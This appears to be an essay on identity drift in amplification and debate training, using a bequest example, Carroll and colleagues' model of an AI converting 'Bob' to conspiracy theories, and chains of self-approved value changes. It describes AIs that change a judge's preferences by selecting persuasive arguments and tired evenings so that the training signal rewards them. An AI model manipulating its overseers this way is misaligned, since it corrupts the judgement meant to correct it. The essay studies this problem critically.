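# Identity drift of extrapolated human preferences in amplification and debate training

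## What it means to train an AI on a person's considered judgement

Developers often train an AI system by having a person, called the judge, compare two outputs and pick the better one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs of that kind. This method depends on the judge being able to tell good outputs from bad, which becomes a problem when the system takes on questions that nobody can assess unaided. Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for handling such questions. Both give the judge help from AI and aim at her considered judgement, which is the verdict she would reach with more time, more knowledge and less bias.

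Nobody has observed a person's considered judgement, so some procedure has to estimate or produce it. This step is extrapolation. The extrapolated preferences may differ so much from the original ones, or may have been reached in such a way, that they no longer count as the same person's. This outcome can be called identity drift, though the term is not established. Most authors who discuss the subject use the term "value drift", though not all in the same sense. *Value Drifts* (2025), for instance, tracks changes in a language model's own values during the later stages of its training. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) comes closer to identity drift by raising the problem of how an AI should assist someone whose informed preferences change through "drift, volition, or transformation".

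### The trouble with immediate answers

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave four reasons why a person's direct answers make a poor target. People have cognitive and ethical biases, and a quick answer mostly reflects fast heuristic thinking. They also lack knowledge. Judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge of medicine and law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Their capacity for reasoning is limited, so nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in their head. Finally, the correct answer is sometimes local to a community. In a trust game, where one player hands over money and another decides how much to return, the right amount to return may depend on what people in that community think a player should do, and an outsider could reason for a long time without finding that out.

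The biases appear even in ordinary circumstances. Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect decades of experiments on them in *Constructive Alignment*. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Their stated preferences also change depending on whether the experimenter asks them to choose, rate or name a price.

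Irving and Askell held that the idea of a right answer is still meaningful in such cases. Suppose someone pointed out the judges' biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases, and the judges had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked. Alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, could then mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell identified this with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

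The term comes from John Rawls. In his method, which *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes briefly, a person adjusts her considered judgements, general principles and background theories to one another rather than deducing everything from a single rule. She is in equilibrium when neither her principles nor her particular judgements give her reason to revise the other. A person can reach equilibrium while badly informed, so Irving and Askell set a much higher standard by adding unlimited information and time. Other writers set a lower one. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the comparisons that human raters already supply as a step towards considered judgements, which seems generous, since raters may answer in a hurry.

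The demanding version is still in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans. The goal is oversight as good as a human could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit.

Irving and Askell doubted that the definition works for real people. They thought it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans at all, and they cited Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If there were such a being, any careful way of removing a person's ignorance and bias would reveal the same one. Otherwise, the process partly constructs the person it arrives at, and different ways of carrying it out may produce different people.

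Psychological evidence suggests that people construct their preferences, at least in part. Kanwal and Tran conclude from the framing experiments that asking for a preference affects how it forms. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations by reflecting, and that prompting them to reflect gives more stable answers. Stability is welcome, but it does not show that a different course of reflection would have led to the same answers. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith raises this worry about the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, a view he had long leaned towards. He counts circularity and indeterminacy among its problems, and doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions.

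Irving and Askell had a partial reply. They expected disagreement and uncertainty to persist even at equilibrium, and they counted an AI as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and acts accordingly, if necessary by waiting for people to deliberate further. This is sensible when the uncertainty is visible, but it offers less protection when the extrapolation produces a confident answer that the judge by then agrees with.

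### Two ways of extrapolating a judge

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and passing these to copies of the current AI. Developers then train the next AI to imitate the result. After some rounds, the system gives answers that no human has fully worked through. These answers stand in for what the person would have said if she could have consulted many capable assistants. Whether she would have given them depends on how well her way of weighing considerations is preserved when the question is broken into parts.

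In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs argue before a human judge and that training reward the one that convinces her. They hypothesized that the best play in this game yields honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge", because she can follow arguments that she could never have found. To save human time, they suggested that a model trained to predict her verdicts could settle most of the debates. After training, the AI can state its answer without a debate, so the user gets an answer that would probably have convinced the judge if she had heard the arguments.

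### A bequest and three changes of mind

Suppose a woman has to divide a bequest of £100,000 between the hospice in her town and a charity that pays for life-saving treatment abroad, where the same money goes much further. She gives weight to closeness. The hospice serves her neighbours, and its nurses looked after her mother. Her immediate answer is £70,000 for the hospice and £30,000 for the charity. She is also the judge for an AI in training, and after the AI helps her, she settles on £20,000 for the hospice and £80,000 for the charity.

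Suppose the AI helped her by showing her a fact. She had believed that the hospice would have to close a ward unless it found £70,000, and the AI showed her accounts clearly showing that the county had already covered all but £20,000. Learning this doesn't change what she cares about.

Now suppose that she learned no new fact, but the AI asked her what closeness meant in this case. After some days' thought, she decided that she had been thinking of a debt of thanks to the nurses, and that a larger bequest did not make the debt larger. £20,000 seemed to her enough to honour it. She now weighs things differently, but the reason was already hers, and the woman who first said £70,000 would probably have recognised it if someone had put it to her.

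Or suppose that the AI tried many arguments and kept the ones that changed the amount she planned to leave. Calling closeness a kind of favouritism worked, particularly late in the evening. After several weeks she believes that closeness doesn't matter, and she leaves the hospice £20,000 only to avoid a quarrel with her brother. She is content with this. If anyone had described the process to her beforehand, she would have refused to go through it and disowned the views she now holds.

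The corrected accounts and the debt of thanks caused legitimate change, meaning change that the judge has good reason to accept as her own, while the weeks of pressure caused drift. The sums are the same in every version, so a training process that stores only her verdicts has no record of which history led to them. Asking which division is morally best does not help either, because many moral philosophers hold that distance should not matter when lives are at stake. One of them could welcome the outcome of the weeks of pressure while granting that it was no longer the judge's view.

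Drift can also happen without persuasion. Shah and colleagues note that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest that developers could model these deviations and correct for them automatically. But developers would first have to decide what counts as a deviation. If they classed closeness as a bias, the hospice would lose its money even though the woman hadn't changed her mind.

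Holding her to her starting point would also be a mistake. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. An AI that insisted on £70,000 after she had seen the accounts would serve her badly.

### A standard that moves with the judge

An AI trained to win a judge's verdict can succeed by changing the judge. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a function *H*, which takes a question and the arguments and returns a verdict, and their mathematics keeps *H* fixed. But a person who has read a hundred debates may judge differently than she did before reading any. If *H*₀ is the judge before any exposure to the AI and *H*₁ is the later judge, an answer that would have lost under *H*₀ can win under *H*₁. When *H*₁ supplies the training signal, nothing in that signal shows that the original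 judge would have decided differently.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled this problem formally. The usual model of a decision-making AI has one reward function that scores every action. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state θ (preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can change. In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores the exposure at −100, but he would score it at +100 after becoming a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step takes the loss once and the gain at every later step, so it converts him if the horizon is longer than two steps. No course of action is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively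 ambiguous.

If only the initial Bob's scores count, the AI has no reason to convert him, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule keeps him one. The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose scores should count. Each either left room for undesirable influence or was so risk-averse that in many settings the AI could do nothing. The same numbers can also describe cases where the influence seems welcome, so the formal structure alone may not determine which Bob's scores should count. This result concerns people who change while an AI acts on their behalf. It applies to amplification and debate only if the judge changes during training or the extrapolation aims at a version of her that has changed.

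An experiment with human raters shows how such a shift can look like success. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the experimenters fitted an AI's research ideas to the raters' criteria at one time and collected ratings again later. The newer ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the score of an unaltered idea written by a human rose by 0.44 over the same period. Correcting for that rise eliminated the AI's gain (−0.156, 95% interval −0.766 to 0.454). The interval is wide enough to include a real improvement or a real decline, and the raters may only have become more lenient, without any change in their values. Still, without the unaltered idea for comparison, the higher scores would have looked like an improvement in the AI's ideas.

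### Error, noise and an AI with its own goals

A trained AI can also make ordinary prediction errors about a person. For example, it might predict that the woman with the bequest would on reflection leave the hospice nothing, when she would in fact leave it £20,000. Her considered judgement has not changed, and better data about her should make the prediction more accurate. Under drift, by contrast, the AI can perfectly predict what she will say after the weeks of pressure.

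People's answers also vary for reasons that have little to do with their values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when some considerations favoured one patient and some the other. One changed verdict about a bequest is therefore weak evidence that a person's values have changed.

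Some of the variation followed a trend over time, though. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. This could have been fatigue, which an AI ought to ignore, or preferences settling with practice, which it ought to follow. It was impossible to tell which from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of learning from choices. Models trained on a participant's own answers also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for stable ones. A high error rate may therefore mean that the AI has learned badly or that the person's preferences have changed.

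Drift also differs from an AI pursuing goals of its own. Shah and colleagues reserve the word misalignment for an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, as opposed to one that causes harm by mistake. An AI with hidden aims could wear a judge down on purpose, but the AI in the bequest case needed no such aims. It only kept the arguments that worked, which is what a reward for convincing the judge selects for. Shah and colleagues define knowing broadly enough to include a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that its developers are wrong and that some harmful action is good. Some drift may therefore fall under their definition, though much of it probably falls outside. In the bequest case, the developers wanted the AI to follow the judge's verdicts and it did, and a search for deception or concealed goals could find nothing.

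## When a changed preference still belongs to the judge

In all three histories, the woman with the bequest settled on leaving the hospice £20,000, but only the weeks of pressure looked like drift. To explain the difference, we need a standard for when a changed preference is still the judge's own. There is no agreed list, but work on personal identity, well-being and AI suggests four candidates. The first requires the original judge to accept the final verdict. The second requires each stage of the judge to accept the next. The third requires her to accept the procedure in advance, whatever it yields. The fourth requires enough psychological connection between the judge at the start and the judge at the end, regardless of what anyone accepts.

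None of these treats the judge's final view as decisive. After the weeks of pressure, the woman is content and would say so. Carlsmith points out that this proves little, because someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could also make him remember the brainwashing as the moment he discovered the truth.

### Whose acceptance, and when

If the developers show the original judge only the figure of £20,000, she rejects it in every history because she still believes that the ward will close, so she has to hear the reasons too. When she sees the accounts, she agrees within minutes. The thought about the debt of thanks took her some days to reach, but a good explanation might persuade her in an afternoon. When she hears the claim that closeness is favouritism, she disagrees. So far, checking whether she accepts the verdict sorts the three histories correctly.

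Nothing limits how long the AI may spend explaining. If it can explain for several weeks and choose which evenings to do it, the explanation is a form of pressure, and the person who finally agrees is no longer the original judge. A time limit prevents this, but it also rules out conclusions that really do take a long time to understand, which are the ones people want amplification and debate for.

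Stepwise acceptance needs no such limit, because each version of the judge only has to accept a version slightly different from herself. But suppose the pressure lowered the woman's figure by £2,000 an evening for twenty-five evenings. On the first evening £68,000 seems a reasonable second thought, and on the next so does £66,000. Consecutive versions of her accept each other, yet the woman who said £70,000 would reject the woman who says £20,000. Acceptance isn't transitive, a point that also underlies Stuart Armstrong's argument about chains of approved steps. All three histories pass the stepwise test, so it cannot distinguish drift from legitimate change.

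A better test here is whether the judge would accept the procedure in advance. She would happily agree to look at the hospice's accounts without knowing what is in them, and to have someone ask her what she means by closeness and give her time to think. She would refuse to let an AI pick times when she was tired and try arguments on her until one of them changed the figure. Because she agrees before she knows the result, she can still learn something unwelcome.

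But she accepts or refuses a description, and "a series of conversations with a well-informed assistant" truthfully describes the weeks of pressure. A fair description would have to include how the AI picks its arguments.

"Whatever it yields" is also a large promise. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and direct logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert him too, though he would be glad afterwards that he had read it. If he may refuse to read it because of how it would change him, he is judging the outcome, and the standard again depends on whether he accepts the verdict. If he may not refuse, he is bound by consent he gave in ignorance. One compromise is to tell people how a procedure usually turns out before they agree to it, then hold them to the result. This loses some of the openness that made the standard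 attractive, since people will decline procedures that tend to produce results they dislike.

### The boy, the officer and the general

The remaining candidate, psychological connection, comes from a dispute about what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke held that you are whoever did the things you remember doing. In 1785 Thomas Reid objected with the case of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as a young officer, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general remembers nothing the boy did, so Locke's view also implies that he is not the boy.

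Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) avoids the contradiction by separating two relations. Psychological connectedness comes in degrees and consists of direct links, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention carried out later, or a belief or desire that lasts. Parfit called it strong when there are at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections, so the general is continuous with the boy even though there may be few direct links between them.

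As a test for drift, continuity has the same fault as stepwise acceptance. If each stage of a judge keeps 95% of the previous stage's links to the original judge, only about 28% of the original links remain after twenty-five stages (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). Each change is small and continuity is never broken, so a developer who compared only neighbouring stages would see nothing wrong. Detecting the drift requires comparing the first stage with the last.

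Even then, an overall count gives the wrong answer about the bequest. After the weeks of pressure, the woman still has nearly all her memories, friends and habits, and she still dreads quarrelling with her brother. She is obviously the same person. Only one concern has changed, so the count should cover only concerns that bear on the bequest. On this narrower count, closeness survives in a narrower form in the version where she thinks about her debt to the nurses, but disappears after the weeks of pressure.

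Counting surviving concerns sorts the histories correctly, but partly by luck. If she had reasoned her way out of caring about closeness on her own, she would have lost the same concern and the count would be the same. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is preserved whatever causes the connections. But whether a preference is still the judge's depends in large part on what caused it to change, which the count leaves out.

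### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers of well-being also ask when a person's improved preferences should guide what others do for her. A thirsty man wants to drink what is in his glass until he learns that it is poison. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) uses this case to show the appeal of thinking that more information improves our desires. This idea seems to lead easily to the view that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if fully informed.

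That can't be quite right, as crazy88 and a co-author explain in a LessWrong post. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. So several philosophers made the informed self an adviser. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) gives a more general schema: something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists what the schema leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

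A considered judgement is close to the advice of such an adviser, so developers who aim at one inherit the objections.

One problem is that full information may not have a single result. Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly attends to all the available relevant information. Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can move people differently when represented differently, and that no representation is neutral. The woman could see the charity's results as a table of lives saved per £1,000 or as a film about one child. Both may be accurate and vivid, and she may well divide the money differently after each. Showing her both would not solve this, because the order may matter. Carlsmith suspects that a person who read the same books and had the same experiences in a different order could end up with quite different values.

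David Sobel added four objections in 1994, which crazy88 sets out. An informed person's outlook changes over time, so there are many advisers and they may disagree. Sobel also held that some lives can only be judged from the inside, and that living one can spoil a person for judging another. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that suddenly remembering a life is enough to judge it fairly, and thought the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser might also think her ordinary counterpart so limited by comparison as to be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying diagnosis that the limits these theories remove help to shape our capacity to value. In the bequest example, the woman cares about her hospice partly because it is the only one she knows well.

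Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned the adviser's authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but if she has none herself, it is unclear why an empathetic adviser's wishes should move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. Fully appreciating both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness takes two different characters, and someone who could do both might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

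Norlin plausibly replies that these arguments count against giving a person everything there is to know, but perhaps not against giving her everything she is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept such an account. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also separates informed preferences from ideal ones and defends the informed kind. An informed preference seems enough for the bequest, since the woman needs only the accounts, the charity's results and a few quiet days.

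But developers can't fully rely on this reply, because amplification and debate are meant to go beyond what the judge could work out herself. The more the help exceeds what she could take in, the more Rosati's question applies.

Rosati also objects that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations and so ignores her ideals about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by counting those ideals among her motivations. The tactless friend who wishes she were kinder then has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder adviser. If she has no such wish, the reply doesn't establish that she has this reason.

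crazy88's post takes another route. A theory of what value *is* has to be right in every case, whereas a method for finding out what someone values only has to be accurate enough. The method could be a parliament: simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. This gives a way to combine the many advisers, and nobody has to live several lives and forget them. The post admits that the "better off dead" worry remains, that no member of the parliament will have experienced every life, and that careless selection could produce "a vote by the mad".

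One commenter on the post also rejected the idea that a life must be judged from the inside. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he did not consider that a reason to give him any. He wanted to assess the addict's experience by his current values, which makes his original self the judge again.

These replies justify ruling out some answers, but not picking out a single considered judgement. Carlsmith observes that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any would spend their resources on eating bricks. Suppose that twenty reasonable ways of informing the woman led her to leave between £10,000 and £35,000 to the hospice. Then £70,000 was a mistake by her own standards, whichever way she is informed. But £20,000 is only one of the answers she might have reached, so a developer who records it as *the* considered judgement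 claims too much.

### Experiences that nobody can preview

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for advance acceptance in particular. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned without having them, and also change what she cares about most. Paul's examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. The person can't know beforehand what the change will be like, and afterwards she judges it by preferences that it gave her. Rosati opens her article with similar choices, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a case in which you will prefer being unmarried if you marry, and prefer being married if you stay single. It is then unclear which preferences should decide whether you marry.

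Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences to discover who they would become. They then accept a procedure without claiming to know its result. Suppose the woman could spend three months at one of the charity's clinics before dividing the money. She can't know how the visit would affect her, but she might want to find out, and then any change would be one she had chosen to risk.

An AI that only predicts what she would think after the three months doesn't give her that choice. Even if its prediction is correct, she never agreed to become the woman whose preferences it now uses, and she might have preferred to stay at home.

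### Distance, spread and muddle

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed basing the goals of a future superintelligent AI on what humanity would want under improved conditions. It starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, so in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Like Fred, the woman who learned the truth about the hospice's accounts had first formed her preference without knowing a relevant fact.

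For harder questions, the AI would have to extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". The proposal is that it follow those wishes as far as they agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates some of these conditions more strongly, so that people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did, consider all the arguments and know themselves perfectly. People's wishes can change a lot under such extrapolation. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in whether a random pattern in a grid simulation eventually dies out.

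Yudkowsky describes three quantities that indicate how far an extrapolation can be trusted. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in the result. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute today. The range from £10,000 to £35,000 would count as spread in the woman's volition.

Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Bykvist's reluctant spouse is muddled in this way, and so is the woman if she would wish she had divided the money differently whatever division she chose.

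Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, and the extent to which the extrapolation reached it by firm steps. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as with the accounts. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the answer became obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky's example is Fred's decision to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. At long distance, the present person would not understand the result at all.

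None of these distances describes the weeks of pressure well. The original judge fully understands what it means to call closeness favouritism, and she disagrees. The firm steps are missing, but the essay doesn't define them. Spread is more useful here. If the same AI, with the same freedom to choose its arguments and the evenings to make them, could have talked her into leaving the hospice all £100,000, the outcome reflects what the AI was pushing for more than anything in her.

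Carlsmith considers a similar test, which treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. He notes that people's attachment to their home town fails this test, since they would have loved another town had they grown up there. The woman's loyalty to her hospice presumably began in much the same way. Applying the test to everything she values would remove the concern that the AI attacked. It makes more sense to apply it only to changes that the training produces, because the aim is to represent the judge as she was before it, however she came to be that way.

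Yudkowsky also suggests what to do when distance, spread or muddle is large. If distant future selves placed a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp, this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Later in the same essay, however, he demotes the rules about influence because they might make it too hard to move on from the programmers' first attempt.

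### A veto for the prejudiced

Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, a person settles the matter by saying "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." But he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and the same question arises if the original judge can reject an AI's extrapolation. People who could veto every unwelcome conclusion would never get rid of a prejudice. If Americans in 1800 had been shown America in 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this.

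A variation on the bequest example shows this. Suppose the charity's patients mostly belong to a faith that the woman's parents taught her to despise, and she plans to leave the charity nothing. The AI helps her exchange letters with some of its nurses. Over a year she finds them much like the nurses who looked after her mother. Her contempt fades, and she leaves the charity £80,000.

By most of the standards, this looks the same as the weeks of pressure. In both cases, the judge at each stage accepts the next stage, the original judge rejects the result, and an attitude that mattered to the decision is gone. A veto that blocks one change also blocks the other.

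There are two ways to tell them apart using the original judge's own views. If she already believed that people should be judged by what they do, her contempt conflicted with that principle, as Fred's hatred did with his, and losing it corrected her by her own standards. Or she might accept the procedure that changed her preference. Many people would agree, if asked in general terms, to meet those they are judging, but far fewer would agree to weeks of selected arguments.

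If she holds no such principle and refuses to read the letters, nothing in the original judge supports the change. The change might still be a moral improvement, and an AI that brought it about might be doing good, but its developers would be serving their own moral view and could no longer claim to represent her. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that extrapolation will make people better. It still seems preferable to treating a moral improvement as her own whether or not she had any basis for it, since anyone sure enough of their own morality could then say the weeks of pressure corrected a prejudice in favour of neighbours.

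A limited veto reduces the damage. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who could approve or reject the extrapolated outcome but not change it. In training, the original judge's rejection could similarly keep a new verdict out of the training data until someone had examined how it arose, without restoring the old verdict. A prejudiced judge could then delay a correction but would not necessarily prevent it.

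Used like this, acceptance of the verdict still works as an alarm, but genuine moral discoveries will set it off as well as manipulation, so somebody has to investigate each time. The connection between the first judge and the last shows how much there is to investigate, but not whether the change was good. Stepwise acceptance is too permissive to rely on by itself. We therefore have to rely mainly on the judge accepting the procedure in advance, provided that she hears how the AI will choose what to show her and where such procedures tend to lead. Even then, she consents to changes she can't fully foresee, and if she refuses every procedure that might correct her, an AI that represents her will keep her mistakes. These tests are also hard to turn into measurements, because we can't ask the original judge once training has changed her.

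## How small approved changes add up

In one version of the bequest example, twenty-five changes that each seemed reasonable at the time cost the hospice £50,000. An AI was steering the woman toward those changes, but a person's own wish to become better might change her just as much. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) raised this possibility as an objection to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and said that he didn't trust even his own extrapolated wishes.

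### From altruism to a world of objects

Armstrong imagines a series of versions of himself, each choosing the values of the next. Armstrong 1 would like to be more altruistic and value other humans more. Armstrong 2 turns himself into a perfect utilitarian towards humans, giving everyone's welfare equal weight, and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should matter more than animals and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, so he includes all living things. Because viruses blur the line between living and non-living, Armstrong 5 decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 reflects that anything may be beautiful to someone, and values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should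 try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in an unchanging world.

Armstrong claimed only that something like this could happen, but that was enough for him to want his initial values to prevail in any large conflict with later ones. He also denied that Armstrong 7 deserves deference just for having started out as him, since torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have started from his too.

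An imaginary critic in the post objects that torture is different, since Armstrong 7 lies at the end of a path that Armstrong 1 wanted to follow. Armstrong replies that he wants a different path now that he knows where this one ends. He isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives or learning more, all of which sound good to him. His answer is reasonable, but it only helps if someone shows Armstrong 1 the end of the path before an AI acts on it.

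### Which step was the mistake?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a short scene in which he shows the sequence to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation should not work. The AI registers the example, then asks him which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibits it. In a continuation by a commenter called cousin_it, the human admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI agrees, and asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe. Finding the rule may therefore require the kind of upgrade that the rule is supposed to govern.

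Other commenters tried to answer the AI's question. Manfred chose the first transition, arguing that "more altruism" is too vague a goal to protect what a person values, and that getting several steps right without knowing what you were doing would be quite a coincidence. Another commenter, lukstafi, chose the last, since the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them. A reader called bartimaeus objected that even if there is no exact point at which a mind becomes sentient, it doesn't follow that all living things are equally sentient, and Armstrong 4 could have looked for a way to give them different weights. Finally, moridinamael noticed that Armstrong 5's decision to value all worthwhile things is circular, a mistake that a more intelligent successor ought to catch more easily than Armstrong 1 would.

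The objection about boundaries seems the best of these because it identifies an error that Armstrong 1 could recognise. Still, although the commenters agreed that the chain ends badly, they placed the mistake at different points along it, which seems to support Yudkowsky's point that a bad example doesn't supply a rule. Repairing this chain wouldn't settle the matter either. When another reader said that destroying life doesn't follow from valuing everything, Armstrong told him to substitute a value drift of his own.

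Lukas Gloor argued that Armstrong 1's dislike of the conclusion proves little, because he has not yet heard the arguments that persuaded the later versions of him. Gloor imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would also support rights for women. The man is right about that implication, but his horror at it comes from a false picture of the world. Armstrong 1's values may likewise have implications that he would now find absurd. Gloor was still nearly certain that the chain in the post had gone wrong, but he based this on the reasoning at each step rather than on the conclusion.

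Gloor's defence works if each step draws out what Armstrong 1's values already imply. The woman's thought about her debt to the nurses did this, because she started from a reason she already had. But when Armstrong 2 makes himself a perfect utilitarian, he changes what he cares about rather than inferring anything, and the changed man then judges the next proposal. After several such changes, each version of him may reason flawlessly from his own values and still reach conclusions that Armstrong 1's values never implied. A person going through the process may not be able to tell an inference from a change of values, because a new value can feel like an old one properly understood.

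### Gandhi and the pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a LessWrong post, tells a similar story without any arguments in it. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he is offered the same amount to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and the money could save lives.

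The offer is then repeated. Suppose that each Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5% more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill, and he is now comfortable going down to 90%. He takes five more, and this continues until he is killing people.

Gandhi tolerates a small change only for the sake of something else, whereas Armstrong's successors want to be different people. Gandhi's story is therefore closer to what might happen to a judge who accepts slightly altered standards because the AI's help is useful. In both Gandhi's story and Armstrong's, each step weakens resistance to the next. The post suggests that slippery slopes are real wherever a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies.

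The proposed remedy is a fence, an arbitrary limit that Gandhi commits to in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He then collects $5 million and keeps 95% of his pacifism. This limit works for Gandhi because he knows what each pill does and can count them, but Armstrong 1 has no such way to measure how far he has moved.

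Refusing the first pill would be safest, but refusing every change can lock in mistaken values. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes Ancient Greeks who have a powerful AI to instruct and are wise enough to suspect that they may be wrong about some things. If they gave it their current values, later generations would have to live with their mistakes. The article also considers whether people today would want their off-the-cuff definition of "liberal democratic values" to bind them a million years from now. Vratko_Polak, a commenter on Armstrong's post, illustrated the point with children who foresee that they will come to care more about work and less about play, dislike the prospect, and set about solving the "problem of growing up".

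### A thousand careful steps

Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge's concern for closeness survives each step of an extrapolation with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps. It survives *n* steps with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for a thousand steps. After a thousand steps the concern has probably gone, even though each step had only a 0.1% chance of removing it.

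In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for AI systems that build their own successors. If a technique for keeping them aligned is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and just over 60% after 500. This calculation concerns the behaviour of AI systems, not a judge's values. It is also disputed whether each round of amplification can preserve a property from the round before.

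The calculation depends heavily on the steps being independent. If the only risk were a single hidden flaw that ruined the whole procedure, and the flaw had a 0.001 chance of being present, the entire chain would have the same 0.999 chance of preserving the concern as each step. The calculation also treats every loss as permanent. If a judge who had lost the concern had a 1% chance of recovering it at each later step, the probability that she had it would never fall below about 91%, however long the chain.

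### Eleven steps in one direction

A concern can also weaken without disappearing. We can represent this by listing the weight a person gives each consideration and treating the list as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two such arrows match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

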